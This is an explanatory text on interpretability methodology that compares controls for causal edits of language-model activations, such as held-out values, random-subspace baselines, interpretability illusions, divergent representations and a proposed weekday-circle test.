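Shuffling the labels is a related control, and how strict it is depends on how they are shuffled. If every training pair gets an independent random label, the class can succeed only by memorising, which a held-out test will detect. A consistent wrong rule, such as "the carry adds 7", is a stricter control because a map can learn it and generalise. For a class fitted to an ordered feature, the natural control is to shuffle the order of the values, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did with their helix.

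### Values left out of the fit

Testing on held-out values can reveal memorisation, as in the helix experiments. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, ran a more demanding version of this test with linear edits. A typical text was "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." They used DAS to find a subspace that controls which colour the model reports, then applied it unchanged to other kinds of context, such as beliefs, hypotheticals and the past. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the transferred subspaces changed the answer as intended in 81–85% of cases, against 28–38% for random subspaces of the same size. Subspaces trained on the past also worked on the future, a context the researchers added later, in 81–90% of cases across three models.

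Parasites can pass this check too. Sutter and colleagues trained an edit in which the subject of a review, food or entertainment, controls whether Llama calls the review positive or negative. On nouns and adjectives absent from training, the edit still multiplied the odds of the target label by 37. Testing on unseen words rules out memorisation of the training words, but both directions the parasite relies on also work for new words.

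### A simpler class of matched size

When a larger class beats a smaller one, the network may have the structure that the larger class allows, or the extra parameters may have helped in some other way. The carry results fit both explanations until the control rules are added. The comparison therefore needs another class with a different form but about as many free parameters as the larger one.

The best example is from Momeni and colleagues, whose rank-2 edit matched the spiral without any rotation. A helix needs to be compared with another class that has the same number of functions. Comparing a class with a larger one that contains it isolates a single ingredient, if the scores come from held-out data.

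### Many random subspaces

A random subspace shows how much an edit can achieve without finding anything. Steele and colleagues measured this by copying activations along different directions in layer 34 of Qwen's 36 layers:

| What the edit copies | Share of answers changed as intended |
|---|---|
| A random direction | 0.583 |
| The difference between the averages for two contexts | 0.583 |
| One direction learned by DAS | 0.883 |
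| Two directions learned by DAS | 0.967 |
| Four directions learned by DAS | 1.000 |

Without the first row, the second would look like a moderate success. The baseline also differed between models, reaching 0.70 in Falcon3 3B, so each model and edit needs its own control.

A single random vector is not a reliable baseline. In a separate experiment, Steele and colleagues added a vector to the activation instead of copying along a direction. Their designed vector had a success rate of 0.48, while three random vectors ranged from 0.02 to 0.57, so the designed vector could look excellent or poor depending on which one it was compared with. A set of 20 random vectors ranged from 0.16 to 0.58 with a mean of 0.40, and the designed vector did not stand out among them. They tuned the strength of the random vectors in the same way as the designed one, which made the comparison fairer because picking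 the best of several strengths raises the score by itself.

If $k$ of $n$ random draws do at least as well as the real edit, a simple estimate of the probability of such a result by chance is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+1}$$

With 20 draws this can never fall below 1/21, or 4.8%. Reaching 1% takes 99 draws.

Random directions are an imperfect control for DAS because they are untrained. The gap between 0.583 and 0.883 therefore includes any improvement that training can achieve by exploiting unrelated directions. A fairer control trains the same class on a wrong rule.

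Steele and colleagues argue that their subspaces are not mere fits because one set controls the colour the model reports, while another controls a conclusion it draws from the colour. But training could produce the same separation by finding one set of subspaces for each kind of output, even if the model normally used neither. Their control with different colours in the source text is more convincing. The edited model usually gave the colour of the painting in its own text, and gave the source's colour in at most 13% of cases. The edit therefore changed which colour the model selected, and did not simply push it towards a colour word.

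### Whether edited activations resemble natural ones

An edit can also succeed by putting the network in a state that never occurs in normal runs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that such states are hard to avoid. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, and an edit takes the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1). The result, (1, 1), is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Enough swaps like this will produce a point outside any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates.

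The paper then measured how far edited activations stray from natural ones in practice. It used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to turn it into another. Adding a difference of means, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction and running Boundless DAS all produced activations farther from natural ones than natural activations were from each other.

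An activation that strays from its usual values can cause normally unused parts of a network to affect the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this a subspace illusion. In one of their examples, a network copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden neurons with values $(x, 0, x)$ and output weights 0, 2 and 1. Only the third neuron carries the signal. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could change the output but never does, because it is always zero.

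With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, copying along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is what copying the variable $x$ should give, even though the third neuron still holds 1. The edit added part of the difference in the disconnected neuron to the dormant one.

Makelov and colleagues found subspaces of this kind in the feed-forward (MLP) layers of GPT-2 models. They argue that such subspaces are likely in any MLP layer between two components that communicate a feature. Their test splits the direction into a part that the next weight matrix maps to zero and a remainder, then copies activations along the remainder alone. If most of the effect disappears, they count the direction as illusory.

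In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) show that this test can reject the correct direction. In the copying network, the correct direction is the third neuron, (0, 0, 1). The part of it that the output weights use is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and copying along that part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the illusory direction, which therefore does better on the test. Rescaling the parts to length 1 gives 5 for both directions, because a network with a single output uses only one direction and both parts lie along it. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss even larger, which is incorrect for this network. Neither version of the test can identify the illusion here, though the test might work better in a real layer with many outputs.

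Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from real models. In the name-completion task, the suspicious directions in GPT-2's feed-forward layers reached an IIA of at most 4.2%, while the model answered 91.6% of the questions correctly. Makelov and colleagues relied mainly on the change in logit difference, which can halve without changing the answer, as when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. In the factual recall task, they trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on that same pair. This criticism seems right, and it makes the illusion less of a concern for an edit with a high IIA on held-out data.

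The two groups also disagree about the word "illusion", since Wu and colleagues regard these effects as ordinary facts about how networks are built. Whether the word fits depends on the claim, because the edit to (3, 2, 1) shows that this subspace can control the output but not that the network normally sends $x$ through it.

Distance from normal states would not have shown which edit was correct. Normal states of the copying network have the form $(x, 0, x)$. The correct edit, which copies only the third neuron, gives (1, 0, 5), at a distance of 2.83 from the nearest normal state. The illusory edit is closer, at 2.45. But the output ignores the first neuron. In the other two neurons, the correct edit gives (0, 5), exactly as in a normal run on input 5, while the illusory edit gives (2, 1), which no input produces. The paper on divergent representations similarly calls a divergence harmless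 to many claims if it does not affect later computation. Experimenters should therefore compare activations only along directions that later layers use, although these are hard to identify in a deep nonlinear network.

Divergence can also have delayed effects. In one small network from that paper, adding a difference of means changes the answer from B to A, but for one of the two B inputs this works only by activating a unit that is inactive in every normal state. A change of context that would not affect a normal run can then change the edited network's answer to a third option, C. The paper's suggested fix, moving edited activations back among natural ones, removes the effect here. However, it moves them to the average of the two A states, which the network does not classify as A either. A failure after such a projection can therefore come from the averaging, which is a reason to be careful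 with centroids too.

The most useful test compares the edited activation with the one the edit was supposed to produce. Gupta and colleagues created texts that allow this for weekdays by taking web excerpts that end in a weekday and replacing the last word with each of the seven days. The preceding text stays the same, so the "Thursday" version gives the activation that an edit from Monday to Thursday should produce. This comparison would also expose the parasite in the gender example. The edited activation (1, 1) looks natural because "women" would be there, but it should have matched "woman" at (1, −1).

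An experimenter can build the same idea into training. The paper on divergent representations adds a penalty that pulls each edited activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a synthetic task, the earth mover's distance was 0.032 after training on behaviour and 0.007 after training on this penalty alone, which left IIA near its maximum. Alignments that diverged less from natural activations also worked better on classes left out of training. The paper acknowledges that a smaller distance reduces but does not eliminate the risk of activating hidden pathways.

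### What block identifiability guarantees

Two researchers may find the same block in a network but describe it with different coordinates. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* proves which changes of coordinates preserve every causal abstraction built on the blocks. The allowed changes are to apply any invertible function within each block and then rearrange the coordinates, while keeping track of which coordinates belong to which block. Any other change breaks at least one abstraction, though it may leave a particular one intact.

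The paper's example of a harmful change is relabelling $(a, b)$ as ($a$ XOR $b$, $b$), which also let the four-input network match a wrong algorithm. After this change, the edit "set the first coordinate to 0" becomes "copy the second coordinate into the first", which no longer sets a variable to a fixed value.

The guarantee assumes that the network and the algorithm are deterministic, that the blocks are fixed, that each edit overwrites whole blocks, and that an exact abstraction is already known. It provides no way to find one. The only experiment used autoencoders trained on synthetic data. Of ten retrained models, four reconstructed the data well enough to keep, and edits transferred accurately to those four.

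A parasite that passed every interchange test would satisfy the theorem's assumptions as well as a real feature would, so the theorem cannot distinguish them. The invertible functions within a block can also scatter the seven weekdays over their plane in any order. Swapping whole blocks gives the same results before and after this scattering, so such swaps can show that a plane encodes the day but not that the days form a circle.

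### A proposed test with two missing days

A test of the circle has to write a point that no activation supplied. The following one is a proposal and not a published experiment. Number the days from Monday as 0, leave out Wednesday and Saturday, and fit a one-frequency circle to the other five centroids:

$$\mu_d \approx c + p\cos\tfrac{2\pi d}{7} + q\sin\tfrac{2\pi d}{7}$$

Least squares has to find three vectors from five centroids, so the fit can be wrong. It also determines where the missing days should be. For Wednesday, the prediction is

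$$m_{\text{Wed}} = 0.116\,\mu_{\text{Mon}} + 0.627\,\mu_{\text{Tue}} + 0.556\,\mu_{\text{Thu}} + 0.027\,\mu_{\text{Fri}} - 0.326\,\mu_{\text{Sun}}$$

and Saturday's is its mirror image. The experimenter then edits "Two days from Monday is" in an early layer, replacing $h$ with $h - \mu_{\text{Mon}} + m_{\text{Wed}}$. The edit succeeds if the model gives the answer it normally gives for Wednesday. Writing the real Wednesday centroid shows the best score one could expect. The two missing days must play no part in choosing the layer.

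The circle can fail this test even if the model uses it. Suppose again that each day also has its own direction, outside the circle's plane, that adds as much to the day's logit as the circle does. The prediction puts Wednesday in exactly the right place on the circle, but it contains none of Wednesday's own direction, 0.627 of Tuesday's and 0.556 of Thursday's. With the same sharpness as in the earlier example of a straight line from Monday to Thursday ($\kappa = 8$), the model would give Tuesday 59% of the probability, Thursday 33% and Wednesday 8%. Wednesday comes first only if a day's own direction adds less than about 60% as much as the circle. A failure would therefore show that the circle alone does not determine a day's activation, but it would not show that the model ignores the angle.

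A class with a free point for each day, such as a constant and three sine-cosine pairs, fits the five known centroids exactly wherever Wednesday and Saturday are placed. It therefore predicts no position for those two days that could be written into the model. A curve with two frequencies also fits the five centroids exactly, so there is no error by which to judge the fit, but it does predict positions for the other two days.

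There are 21 ways to leave out two of the seven days. Each gives two predictions, and testing each prediction with seven durations makes 294 edited questions. The experimenter can repeat all 294 for each of the 360 ways to arrange seven days around a circle. If the calendar order scored highest, the probability of that happening by chance would be below 0.3%.

### Which checks each class has faced

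In the table, "passed" means the result supports the edit as evidence about the network, and "failed" means the class also succeeded where it should not have. A dash means the experiments discussed so far give no result for that check, though other researchers may have run it. The helix has results for the most checks. The weekday circle of Engels and colleagues has results for few, but some of the checks are less urgent there because the circle is tightly constructed.

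| Class of edit | Random network | Wrong algorithm or order | Held-out values | Simpler class | Random subspaces | Natural activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle in a plane | — | — | — | Partly run | Steering only | — |
| Helix | — | Passed | Passed | Passed | No better in one test | — |
| Fitted curve or surface | — | — | — | Straight line only | — | Outputs only |
| Flexible learned map | Failed | Failed | Mixed | Simpler maps were more informative | — | — |
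| Controller in a tested subspace | — | — | Mixed | Partly run | Passed | Length limit only |
| Onion or spiral | — | Mixed | — | Mixed | — | — |
| Dictionary plane or block | — | — | — | Partly run | Passed | — |
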